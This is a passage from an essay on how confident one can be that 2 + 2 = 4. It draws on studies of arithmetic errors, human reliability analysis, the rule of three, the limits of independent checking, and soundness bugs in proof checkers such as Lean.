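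Higher confidence makes the imagined list absurdly long. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, a million statements would take about a year. A trillion would take about 950,000 years, or some 12,000 lifetimes of 80 years, far more than the hundred lifetimes Yudkowsky suggests.

In a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*, Peter de Blanc describes asking someone in an online chat late one night in 2006 whether 7 was prime. The other person said yes, with probability 1, and agreed to pay him $100 if it ever turned out not to be. De Blanc had openly said that he was trying to win their money or teach them a lesson. The bettor accepted the same terms for 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused 27, accepted 29 and 31, refused 33, and continued correctly as far as 49. De Blanc then offered 51, which is 3 × 17, and the bettor accepted eight seconds later.

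The bettor got one of 17 judgments wrong and complained of having been awake since the previous day. Lack of sleep may not fully explain the error, because a reader of the post admitted taking about a minute to factor 51.

Hallquist (2013), in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, thinks the bettor was careless, and shows how to check 53 properly. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. 53 is odd and doesn't end in 0 or 5, which rules out 2 and 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56. So 53 is prime. This check uses the fact that the bettor missed, that 51 is a multiple of 3.

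Hallquist also finds a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If a well-calibrated person is 99.99% certain of each of 10,000 independent statements, about one of them should be false. It doesn't follow that someone who is 99.99% certain of one statement can produce 9,999 more like it. Hallquist credits this point to Stuart Armstrong, who commented on Yudkowsky's essay that he could strongly believe such a list existed without being able to write it. Anyone who tried would eventually get careless. Hallquist started a list of certainties and soon typed "1 + 0 = 10" when he meant 1 + 9 = 10.

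This reply seems right about what a credence of 99.99% means. But if nobody can write the list, it can't be used to check whether 99.99% is the right figure. As a compromise, Armstrong suggested writing a hundred equally risky statements on some narrow subject and extrapolating. That would probably expose someone whose true error rate was 5%. It could not distinguish an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, because in either case all hundred statements would almost certainly be true.

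The statements also have to be independent, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought it would be easy, given enough time, to list 10,000 statements that deserved at least 99.99% confidence, such as "I am not the Duke of Edinburgh". Someone else suggested safer, less varied statements, such as "My teeth are smaller than Jupiter" and "A Ford Mondeo is smaller than Jupiter". The first commenter objected that these weren't even approximately independent, since they all depend on how big Jupiter is. Ten thousand statements about small sums would have the same weakness, since anyone who had misunderstood addition would get many of them wrong at once.

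### The collider and the lottery

Yudkowsky admits that his own method can conflict with his other judgments. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he considers the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the world. He says he would be much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. This suggests that he puts the collider's risk below one in a million. But he doesn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests that he puts the risk above one in a million.

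He leaves the inconsistency alone and compares it to two maps that disagree. Changing one to match the other would make them consistent without making either more accurate.

A commenter in the discussion thread *when not to use probabilities* argues that he can't leave this unresolved, because it makes his preferences circular. Suppose someone will pick at random from a million statements he believes as firmly as the one about the collider, and destroy the world if the chosen statement is false. He expects more than one of the million to be false, so he would rather face the one-in-a-million lottery. But he would also rather stake the world on the collider statement than on the lottery, and presumably on any other statement he believes just as firmly. So for each statement that might be picked, he would swap the lottery for a bet on that statement. After a million swaps, each of which looked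 like an improvement, he is back with the random pick he wanted to avoid.

The same commenter suggests that Yudkowsky's estimate of his error rate is the honest one, and that his calm about the collider is overconfidence. But his calm could be justified and the estimate too high, because people who imagine making a million statements may be imagining fatigue, typing errors and badly chosen examples, none of which affects the claim about the collider. This second explanation seems better for 2 + 2 = 4, because someone could easily make mistakes in a long list of sums, but it is hard to imagine them being wrong about this one on reflection.

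Very small probabilities are sometimes unavoidable. A commenter on *Infinite Certainty* considers the chance that lightning will strike everyone on Earth tomorrow. If this were as high as one in 10,000 on any given day, we would expect it to happen about once every 27 years. So people should be able to give some claims a credence below one in 10,000, even if they could never recite 10,000 such claims without a mistake. Similarly, "2 + 2 = 1,159" must get a smaller credence than "2 + 2 is something other than 4", because it is only one of infinitely many wrong answers. But this doesn't tell us how small the total credence in all the wrong answers should be.

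### How often people get small sums wrong

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky generally advises that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people shouldn't turn a vague feeling into a probability and then trust it. Psychologists have counted how often people get simple sums wrong, so their results are a natural starting point for an estimate.

*Arithmetic on Your Phone* (Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 90,000 answers, collected in two weeks from 513 people who played an arithmetic game on their phones. Most were Argentinian, and their average age was 26. To pass a level, a player had to get at least 15 of 20 problems right, and correct answers that came too slowly didn't count. Players made more mistakes on problems with larger numbers, but fewer on "ties", in which both numbers are the same.

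The researchers fitted a straight line to the error rates. For ties, the expected rate is:

error rate = 1.2% + 0.051% × (product of the two numbers)

For 2 + 2 the product is 4, so the formula gives about 1.4%, or one wrong answer in 70. For 7 + 8, which isn't a tie, the corresponding formula gives about 5.6%.

The figure of 1.4% comes from a line fitted to the error rates for all ties (sums like 3 + 3), not from a direct count of wrong answers to 2 + 2. Of those 1.4 percentage points, 1.2 don't depend on the size of the numbers. Errors that are as common with small numbers as with large ones look more like slips of the thumb than trouble with adding. The standard error of the 1.2% is 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be half as large.

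Children with difficulties in arithmetic do much worse. *An open trial assessment of "The Number Race"* describes a computer game for children with dyscalculia, a learning difficulty that affects number skills. Before training, the children got 24% of ties wrong but only 8% of other small sums, so ties were not especially easy for them. After training, they got 12% of ties wrong, although their accuracy on addition as a whole didn't improve significantly.

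Ordinary people can also do very badly on a sum that looks easy. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people had to add a series of numbers whose total was 4,100. Only 70 got it right, and 184 of the other 230 gave the same wrong answer, 5,000. People with better memory spans did no better. A vote would have chosen the wrong total by a large margin, so when many people agree on a sum, they may all have made the same mistake.

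### Sums in dreams

A person who asks whether they could be wrong about 2 + 2 may be thinking of a very different state of mind from playing a phone game. The most familiar example is dreaming, in which people often accept absurd things without question.

Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked people questions while they were dreaming in REM (rapid-eye-movement) sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. Four laboratories worked with 36 people, some of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. The sleepers answered by moving their eyes or tensing facial muscles. An American student who heard "8 minus 6" answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice, and gave the same answer when the experimenters repeated the question.

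The teams asked 158 questions during dreams that the sleeper had signalled were lucid. They got 29 correct answers and five wrong ones, so about 15% of the clear answers were wrong. Most of the other questions got no response, and in the rest the judges could not agree on what the signal meant. Some teams asked yes-or-no questions or had sleepers tell sounds apart instead of doing sums, and all the correct answers came from six people.

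Some of the sleepers seem to have done the sum correctly but lost track of the question. One experienced lucid dreamer in Germany received "4 minus 0" as coloured flashes in Morse code and correctly answered 4, but reported on waking that the question had been "4 plus 0". Another correctly answered 3 to "5 minus 2" and later thought the question might have been "6 minus 3".

People who aren't lucid may be worse at noticing mistakes. Konkoly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Strauss and Dehaene recorded people's brain activity while they heard correct and incorrect equations. When people were awake and attentive, their brain activity differed between the two kinds of equation. During REM sleep, the difference mostly disappeared. This helps a doubter more, because it suggests that a false sum would sometimes cause no surprise. It doesn't show that the sleepers believed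 the false sums, or even took them in.

Characters in dreams are bad at arithmetic. In *Lucid dream mathematics* (Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt, 2011), 12 skilled lucid dreamers asked the people they met in their dreams to do sums. Only about a third of the answers were right, and the characters did worse at addition and subtraction than at multiplication and division. The dreamers' own brains must have produced those answers, so a brain that knows arithmetic can still produce many wrong answers. But a dreamer can hear a wrong answer without believing it.

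### What engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists have found

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make errors when they are awake, trained and trying hard, because a mistake in a nuclear power station or an aircraft can be disastrous. One of the best-known methods is THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It gives simple arithmetic, with or without a calculator, an error probability of 0.01, which is close to the figure from the phone game.

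Jeremy Williams's method, HEART, dates from the mid-1980s and gives lower error rates. An analyst chooses the type of task that best fits the job, then multiplies its basic error rate to allow for bad conditions, by up to 11 if time is short. The basic rate is 0.0004 for a familiar, highly practised task that an expert performs with care and has time to correct. Even the lowest rate, for a person responding to a system with the help of an automatic supervisor that accurately reports the system's state, is 0.00002, or about one error in 50,000.

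These figures rest heavily on judgment. Swain and Guttmann had little hard data for many tasks and filled the gaps from their own experience, and Williams drew his rates from a broad reading of the research. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and a third method by having 30 assessors estimate error rates he already knew. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That accuracy is useful for planning a control room, but it gives little reason to trust an estimate of one in a billion.

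Analysts are also wary of very low probability estimates. In 2005 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance suggesting that analysts should not normally put the combined probability of several human failures below about 0.00001. Below that level, causes they usually leave out, such as a heart attack, start to matter.

Few mathematicians have counted their errors, so they offer only limited help with an estimate. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many examples and opinions. One mathematician guessed that 1% of papers were seriously flawed, and another guessed a third. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Corfield (2008), in *Reliability*, quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who often finds mistakes in the journal articles he reads.

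Bad proofs are much more common than false theorems. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting errors in the mathematician David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she repaired all but one paper without any major change to the theorems. But false theorems do sometimes last. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's famous problems, and he died in 1967 still believing it. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

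Scaling these figures down to the size of the proof that 2 + 2 = 4 would be a mistake, because the steps of a proof, like those of a long account, are not equally risky. Errors in research tend to occur where an argument is new or where the author leaves something to the reader, and this proof has no such places.

Computers also make mistakes in arithmetic. A cosmic ray or a stray particle from the chip's own packaging can flip a bit in memory, which engineers call a soft error. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales's estimate that, at a typical error rate, about 40 soft errors should have occurred in a calculation that ran for 77 hours and used 64 gigabytes of memory. Mathematicians have since repeated the calculation about five times and got the same result, so the errors evidently didn't change it.

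At the same rate, soft errors are negligible for a small sum. Hales's figure equals roughly one error per bit in 10^12 hours. If a computer adds 2 and 2 using 100 bits for a millionth of a second, the chance that one of them flips in that time is about 3 × 10^-20.

The computer's answer may be less reliable than that, because processors can have manufacturing defects. In 2021 engineers at Google reported that such defects make a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes miscalculate. Engineers at Meta traced lost data to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The core did other calculations correctly, gave no warning, and would make the same error if the calculation were repeated. If perhaps one machine in a thousand has a defective core, 3 × 10^-20 is a poor guide to whether to trust a particular answer. A defect that affects 2 +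 2 would be far rarer than one that affects any calculation at all, but 3 × 10^-20 does not measure how rare.

### Slips and settled beliefs

People can also go wrong in both of these ways. Someone who presses 5 instead of 4 by accident knows the right answer and will correct the slip as soon as they look at the screen. Someone who was taught a false sum as a child will see the wrong answer on the screen and think it is right.

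Psychologists draw a similar distinction. *The effect of a Schema-based method on correcting persistent errors* cites a classification from the book *Human Error* that separates slips of action from mistakes and from the use of false rules. The paper also describes "persistent errors", which a researcher discovered when students who were regularly tested on basic arithmetic kept making the same errors. The commenter who believed for years that 11 − 6 = 7 made an error of this kind.

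The doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is about settled beliefs. Christensen's M is the claim that a person's belief is false and came from a cognitive mistake. It isn't true of someone like Hallquist, who merely typed the wrong key and never believed that 1 + 0 = 10.

If 1.4% of a group's answers to 2 + 2 are wrong, everyone may slip about once in 70 tries, or one person in 70 may always get it wrong. The group's error rate is the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask the same people several times to distinguish them. Slips would be scattered across the group, and hardly anyone would make the same one twice in a row, whereas people with false beliefs would give the same wrong answers each time. It is hard to take false beliefs seriously as an explanation for adults' errors, since someone who thought that two and two made five would run into trouble every day.

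People can make a consistent error without holding a false belief. Fischer and Shaki (2018), in *Repeating Numbers Reduces Results*, had 47 adults show the results of small sums by pointing to a place on a line and by producing a line of the right length. For ties such as 2 + 2, people pointed further to the left and made shorter lines than for sums such as 1 + 3. They seem to have treated 2 + 2 as slightly smaller than 1 + 3, but presumably all of them would have said that both were 4.

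The people who answered 5,000 are somewhere in between. They probably believed it at the time, and might have bet on it, but most would surely have given it up after adding the numbers again on paper. None of these experiments measured how often a belief survives that kind of check and is still false, which is the rate that matters for 2 + 2 = 4. Their error rates do suggest an upper limit, because people with a settled false belief would normally give the wrong answer. Probably no more than about 1.4% of the phone players had such a belief about 2 + 2. The true share is presumably far smaller, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

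### Whose mistakes count?

The measured rates differ enormously depending on which cases we count. Statisticians call the chosen set of cases the reference class.

| Reference class | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Adults adding the series that came to 4,100 | 77% |
| Published proofs (guesses) | 1% to 50% |
| Children with dyscalculia adding ties, before training | 24% |
| Clear answers from lucid dreamers, not all to sums | 15% |
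| Phone players answering 2 + 2 (fitted) | 1.4% |
| Simple arithmetic by power-station staff (THERP) | 1% |
| The most reliable tasks in HEART | 0.002% |

The highest figure in the table is nearly 40,000 times the lowest. Someone wondering about 2 + 2 might belong to several of these classes at once. De Blanc's bettor, for example, could recognise small primes and hadn't slept for a day. The ability to recognise primes suggests that the bettor would be right about 51, but the lack of sleep suggests that a bet was unwise.

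John Venn drew attention to this problem in the nineteenth century. Everything belongs to countless classes, and an event's frequency may differ in each. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That is sensible for life insurance, where a company can group people by age and occupation and stop narrowing the group when it gets too small.

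The rule doesn't give a usable error rate for 2 + 2 = 4. The narrowest natural class is the class of judgments that 2 + 2 = 4. These judgments all have the same content, so they are either all true or all false. Their error rate must be 0% or 100%, and we would have to know whether 2 + 2 = 4 to say which. The same problem arises with any single theorem. A useful reference class therefore has to include judgments about other things, and someone must decide which of them are similar enough to count.

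One could count the errors among claims that feel as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. This would test the feeling that misleads people, since a false belief about a sum would feel obvious to the person who held it. But feelings of obviousness are hard to compare, and anyone who finds an error in such a claim will be tempted to say that it was never as obvious as 2 + 2. De Blanc's bettor could have said that about 51 after losing the bet. Removing every claim that turns out to be false would leave a class with no known errors, however unreliable the feeling of obviousness is.

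One could also use the error rate on sums of the same difficulty. This is more objective, but it leaves out states in which a person might be wrong about everything at once. A study of healthy, wide-awake volunteers contains few people with delusions, and a researcher would probably exclude the answers of anyone who was obviously confused. Someone worried that they are confused now can't simply assume that they belong with the healthy volunteers, but putting themselves in a class made up only of people with delusions would be just as arbitrary. They would do better to estimate how likely they are to belong to each group and average the groups' error rates, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if they give one chance in a million to being in a state in which people get such sums wrong 10% of the time, that possibility adds one in ten million to their doubt.

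Researchers also need a way to mark the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues could count a player's errors because a computer had the right answers, and the people who programmed it trusted their own arithmetic. If everyone involved had made the same mistake about 2 + 2, the players' answers would have matched the computer's and counted as correct. Counting errors this way could never reveal such a mistake, though that is no reason to think one exists.

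### What a perfect record proves

Suppose someone has settled on a reference class and found no errors in it, which is roughly the position of an adult who can't remember ever being wrong about 2 + 2. How small can they take the error rate to be?

If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians commonly set a 95% upper bound by finding the value of p for which a perfect record would have had only a 5% chance:

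e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Any error rate above 3/n would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. They call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A million clean trials support an error rate of no more than three in a million. By this standard, Yudkowsky's 10,000 statements would not establish 99.99% confidence. A person would have to make 30,000 without a mistake. An error rate of one in a billion would require three billion correct statements, which would take about 2,850 years at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

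Sharing the work among more people allows more trials, but the number is still limited. If all eight billion people alive answered one question every second for 80 years, they would complete about 2 × 10^19 trials. Even if none of them ever made a mistake, the upper bound on the chance of error would be about 1.5 × 10^-19.

This is a limit on what the record can prove, and the true error rate may be far lower. But the record does little to distinguish between very small rates. A million trials would be free of errors with a probability of about 0.905 if the error rate were one in ten million, and almost exactly 1 if it were 10^-20. So a perfect record favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still think them almost equally likely afterwards. If they believe that the rate is 10^-20, that belief must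 come from something other than the count.

They may have good reasons. They may understand why the answer has to be 4 and be able to check each of the ten lines of the proof. Similarly, someone can be confident that the next bachelor will be unmarried without checking a million others. But their confidence then depends on whether their understanding is sound, and a count of correct answers can't establish that with a chance of error as low as 10^-20.

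The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. That is a reasonable assumption for slips, since a person who mistypes one answer will usually type the next one correctly, but not for errors in settled beliefs. An adult may have added 2 and 2 correctly 10,000 times, but for this kind of error those answers are closer to a single trial, because they all rely on one belief learned once. If the adult had learned the sum wrongly, all 10,000 answers could have been wrong.

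It would be fairer to count separate beliefs. There are 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Someone who has checked them all and found that they never had a false belief about any has at most 100 error-free trials, which puts an upper bound of 3% on the chance of error. Pooling the records of 1,000 people would lower the bound to three in 100,000, if they had learned their sums separately and none had learned one wrongly. But the more people we include, the more likely we are to find someone like the commenter who learned that 11 − 6 = 7, and then the record would no longer be perfect. Children also mostly learn addition from the same tables and from teachers who learned it the same way, so the records of 1,000 people would not be independent.

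## How far can checking reduce the chance of error, and what sets the floor?

Ten thousand correct answers are weak evidence for a belief if they all came from the same memory. Checking the belief in different ways should give stronger evidence. Suppose a person gets a sum wrong once in 1,000 attempts and checks it by a method that also fails once in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both methods will fail together once in a million attempts. Another independent check with the same failure rate reduces this to one in a billion. On a logarithmic scale, each check adds about 30 decibels, or ten bits, of evidence.

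Multiplying the error rates is legitimate only if the failures are independent. If a person misread the question, or if every method relies on the same faulty memory, all the checks fail together. A simple model gives this common-cause error a term of its own:

chance of undetected error = c + (1 − c)p^n

Here p is the error rate of one check, n is the number of checks (counting the original calculation as one), and c is the chance of a fault that spoils them all. If that fault is present, no amount of checking helps. If it is absent, every check has to fail separately. With p = 10^-3 and c = 10^-9, the model gives:

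| Checks | p^n | Chance of undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | about 10^-3 |
| 2 | 10^-6 | about 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 4 | 10^-12 | 1.001 × 10^-9 |
| 10 | 10^-30 | 10^-9 |

The fourth check halves the risk, but all later checks together reduce it by only another 0.1 per cent, leaving an error floor of 10^-9.

The model overstates the risk of error in one way, because it treats every joint failure as undetected. People who slip separately will often get different wrong answers and notice that they disagree. If a slip is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong answers, two checks will agree on a wrong answer only once in ten million.

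It is too optimistic in another way, because many shared faults make each check more likely to fail without spoiling every check. Suppose someone is exhausted on one day in 100 and gets 5% of sums wrong on those days, but only 0.05% on other days. Their average error rate is still about one in 1,000. But if they do a sum twice on the same day, the chance that they get it wrong both times is about one in 40,000, rather than the one in a million it would be if the errors were independent. Waiting until the next day to check would help more than checking again at once.

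### Recalling, counting, asking and calculating

Repeating a sum catches most slips if the person works it out again. Someone who has memorised 11 − 6 = 7 can recall it a thousand times without discovering the mistake. The ten-line derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 is a better test because it uses the addition axioms instead of a memorised table. But the same person still has to remember the axioms, and already knows what answer to expect.

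People who already know the answer can miss flaws in an argument for it. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* describes a probability problem that Isaac Newton solved in two ways. He listed the cases correctly, but his more abstract argument for the same answer was completely wrong, and readers did not notice for some 250 years. If Newton already knew what the second argument had to prove, its agreement with the first was hardly a check.

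Counting two pairs of coins doesn't rely on a memorised addition table, so it can expose a false sum learned in childhood. The person counting still has to see the coins, keep track of them and know the number words in order. Someone who distrusts their eyes can count by touch, but a high fever might affect memory, sight and touch together, so a single cause could make all these checks fail.

Other people can catch errors that come from one person's eyesight or memory. If ten people each had an independent error rate of one in 1,000, they would all be wrong once in 10^30 times. That figure is unreliable because people learn from the same tables and are prone to the same mistakes. For example, many volunteers got 5,000 instead of 4,100 when adding the same series.

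Experts can share mistakes too, so agreement between separate proofs can give less support than it seems to. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an account of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Mathematicians treated it as a theorem after one of them published a supposed proof in 1939, and another mathematician produced a new proof in the early 1950s. In the 1960s Vitushkin constructed a related function for which the conclusion was false, which showed that every proof then known was flawed.

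A calculator shares fewer sources of error with the person using it. It works in binary, where 2 is written 10 and 4 is written 100, and uses the same circuits for this sum as for others, rather than looking up the answer in a list that somebody typed in. If everyone had learned 2 + 2 wrongly, a machine with correct rules for adding single digits would give a different answer. But engineers test calculators on sums they already know and would reject one that displayed 5 for 2 + 2, so a calculator's agreement with people isn't completely independent evidence.

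Two calculators with the same chip also share any flaw in its design. Manufacturers use software to verify that a design does what they intended, but this software also has faults. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes automated tests that found bugs in commercial verification tools companies rely on to approve hardware designs. Testers could sometimes get a tool to "prove" that a design computed a value it did not. The suppliers have fixed these bugs, and the article expresses doubt about how dangerous such bugs are. A chip that couldn't add 2 and 2 would probably fail long before anyone relied on it.

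### How reliable are proof checkers?

A proof checker is a program that tests each line of a formal proof against fixed axioms and rules. It would have caught the missing step in Leibniz's proof. In Lean, a widely used system, the part of the program that does this testing is called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaboration in algebra, explains that trust in a verified proof depends on the kernel being correct.

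The most serious fault is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, someone could then use the program to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. *The Equational Theories Project* describes such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent".

People found several such bugs in the summer of 2026, often with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one in July using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs still worked.

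A few days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it only because of a kernel bug. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

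Careful users also run proofs through nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. If each program wrongly accepted one random proof in a million, and their faults were unrelated, both would wrongly accept only one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply when someone designs a proof to exploit faults in both programs.

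Separate programs can also contain the same mistake. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these bogus proofs. The developers believe that another checker, Lean4Lean, does not have that bug, even though it is derived from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean and the kernel probably share some other bugs. So a program's origins are an imperfect guide to which bugs it shares with other programs.

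Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that work on proving this checker correct exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The correctness proof is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean could in principle affect both the checker and the proof that it works.

Using different checkers still helps. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes bugs that could defeat the recommended procedure unless users also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers, had tested 36 by late November 2026, some of them variants of others. Fifteen, including the official one, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the collection. Six others accepted the same invalid proof.

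By the rule of three, correctly rejecting all 97 bad proofs would support an error rate of no more than about 3%, and only if the tests were a random sample of bad proofs. They aren't, and programmers can download them and correct a checker until it passes. One of the 97 concerns the addition of numerals. Of the 36 checkers, 33 rejected it and three reached no verdict.

Another proof assistant, Rocq, had a bug more directly relevant to 2 + 2 = 4. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), a security notice from August, reports that Rocq could accept a proof that a natural number equals its successor. If that number were 3, then 3 would equal 4, and 2 + 2 would equal 3.

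Even if the kernel is correct, a fault elsewhere in the program can mislead users who trust that part too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a bug in a function outside the kernel that cuts up text. The kernel also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic, so Lean can share a fault with a calculator that uses GMP. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions could, in rare cases, make Lean's results unsound. It also limits numerals to 128 megabytes by default, far more than 2 or 4 takes up, partly to stay within the range where the library is described in the Lean Language Reference as "well exercised".

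These discoveries give almost no reason to doubt a checked proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The three exploits in the September release notes all required deliberately constructed input, and a ten-line proof written in good faith contains no such input. One exploit also needed a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Each repair makes the kernel more reliable, although finding so many bugs in one summer suggests others remain.

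Someone still has to check that the program proved the right statement. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a definition of multiplication that doesn't represent multiplication. A theorem that uses it may have a valid formal proof and still not show what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that detects theorems whose assumptions can never be met, such as the assumption that a number is both below and above zero. The statement SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 is short enough for anyone to inspect, but they have to understand the symbols.

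### One mind reads every result

All these checks end with a person reading a screen, hearing a reply or remembering a count. Ten calculators can't help someone who sees a 4 whenever the display shows a 5. The person also has to remember how earlier checks turned out. Christensen points out that a reasoner can think flawlessly up to some moment and then make a mistake, so the person's present memory of the checks might be wrong even if every check was sound.

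A group is better placed than any of its members, because colleagues may notice a delusion that the sufferer can't. But each member learns what the others think through their own eyes and ears. For any individual, c therefore includes the chance that their own mind has gone wrong in a way that affects every check. This part of c is the product of three probabilities:

c = m × h × f

- m is the chance that the person has a cognitive malfunction.
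- h is the chance that the malfunction, if present, hides itself from every check.
- f is the chance that the belief sustained by such a hidden malfunction is false.

If m is one in 1,000, h is one in 10,000 and f is one in 100, then c is one in a billion. Since h and f can't be greater than 1, this part of c can't be greater than m. The malfunction rate is therefore an upper limit on this source of error, and the error floor may be far below it. If one person in 1,000 were deluded, it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody could be more than 99.9% sure of anything. (Other common causes, such as a mistake in what everyone was taught, would have to be added separately.)

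The value of h depends on how varied the checks are. Counting some coins would expose a malfunction that changed only the remembered answer. To stay hidden, a malfunction would also have to affect counting, conversations with other people, and neighbouring sums such as 2 + 3. Introspection also catches some malfunctions. Christensen notes that people can often tell when their thinking is impaired, but sees no reason to suppose that every impairment is noticeable.

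A person whose mind is malfunctioning can also have a true belief. Someone badly confused may still say that 2 + 2 = 4 out of habit. Mathematicians' flawed proofs usually have true conclusions, and a flawed mind may often be right about simple sums for similar reasons.

Beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 are either all true or all false, so a useful estimate of f has to cover simple sums in general. Among people whose malfunction makes some simple sum seem beyond doubt, f is the fraction for whom that sum is false.

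We can use invented figures to compare three possible sources of error. In the row for slips, we assume that three independent checks follow the original calculation.

| Source of error | m | h | f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 10^-3 | 10^-9 | 1 | 10^-12 |
| Lasting delusion | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^-9 |
| Global deception | 10^-12 | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-15 |

Slips are a poor explanation for the error floor because each independent check makes an undetected slip less likely. In the original model, they contribute to p^n rather than to c.

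A person with a lasting delusion can repeat the same check any number of times without discovering the error. But everyday life would make a delusion about 2 + 2 unusually hard to sustain. Delusions are more often about other people, such as a belief that someone is following or betraying the sufferer, and a person with one of these could still add perfectly well.

Global deception means that someone, or something, controls all of a person's evidence, perhaps by running their life as a computer simulation. By definition, no check exposes it, so h is 1. But nobody has measured m, and many such deceptions would not cause errors in arithmetic, since a simulated person can count simulated coins correctly. With the figures in the table, lasting delusion is the largest risk, and varied checks would have to make its h a million times smaller before deception became as large a risk. After that, further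 checks would do almost nothing to reduce the total chance of error.

### Can people simply assume that they are sane?

Anyone who estimates m has to use the mind whose soundness is in question. The estimate may be worthless if that mind is malfunctioning, and there is no malfunction to worry about if it isn't, so it can seem sensible to assume that one is sane and set m to zero.

If the second half of this argument worked, insurance would have been pointless for every house that didn't burn down. The owners couldn't tell in advance which houses would burn, so a small credence in a fire was reasonable for all of them. Similarly, even a healthy person should give some credence to a malfunction they can't completely rule out.

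The first half exaggerates how much a malfunction impairs judgment. De Blanc's sleepless bettor was wrong about 51, but someone in that state can still judge that they are too tired to bet. People can also estimate their reliability when they are well and use that estimate later.

Some malfunctions would leave a person unable to reason about anything. No plan would help much in that situation, so people can usually ignore it when deciding what to do. But ignoring it is different from giving it zero credence. A person who gave it zero credence and followed Bayes's rule could never accept a doctor's warning that they had such a malfunction.

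Christensen is willing to allow a presumption of rationality that needs no supporting evidence, but he insists that it falls far short of absolute confidence. Similarly, he says, we might let people trust their eyes by default, but even someone who has never seen a mirage isn't entitled to be certain that the world is exactly as it looks.

Hume considered a related attempt to dismiss sceptical arguments. If the arguments are strong, reason must have some authority, and if they are weak, they can't overturn our other conclusions. Hume thought this reply was too quick. The sceptic uses reason to attack reason, so our confidence in reason and our confidence in the sceptical argument decline together until we have none in either. The fact that the argument undermines itself therefore doesn't give us back our certainty.

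Applying a very small doubt to the reasoning behind it hardly reduces the doubt. Suppose the reasoning behind a one-in-a-billion doubt has a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupt, and the doubt would disappear if the reasoning were corrupt. The doubt should then fall by only a billionth of its size.

### Greater than zero, but how much greater?

A more serious objection is that no evidence fixes a positive minimum for c. A record without errors gives only an upper bound on the chance of error. If someone proposes 10^-12 as the floor and a critic asks why it shouldn't be 10^-15, they may have no data to settle the matter.

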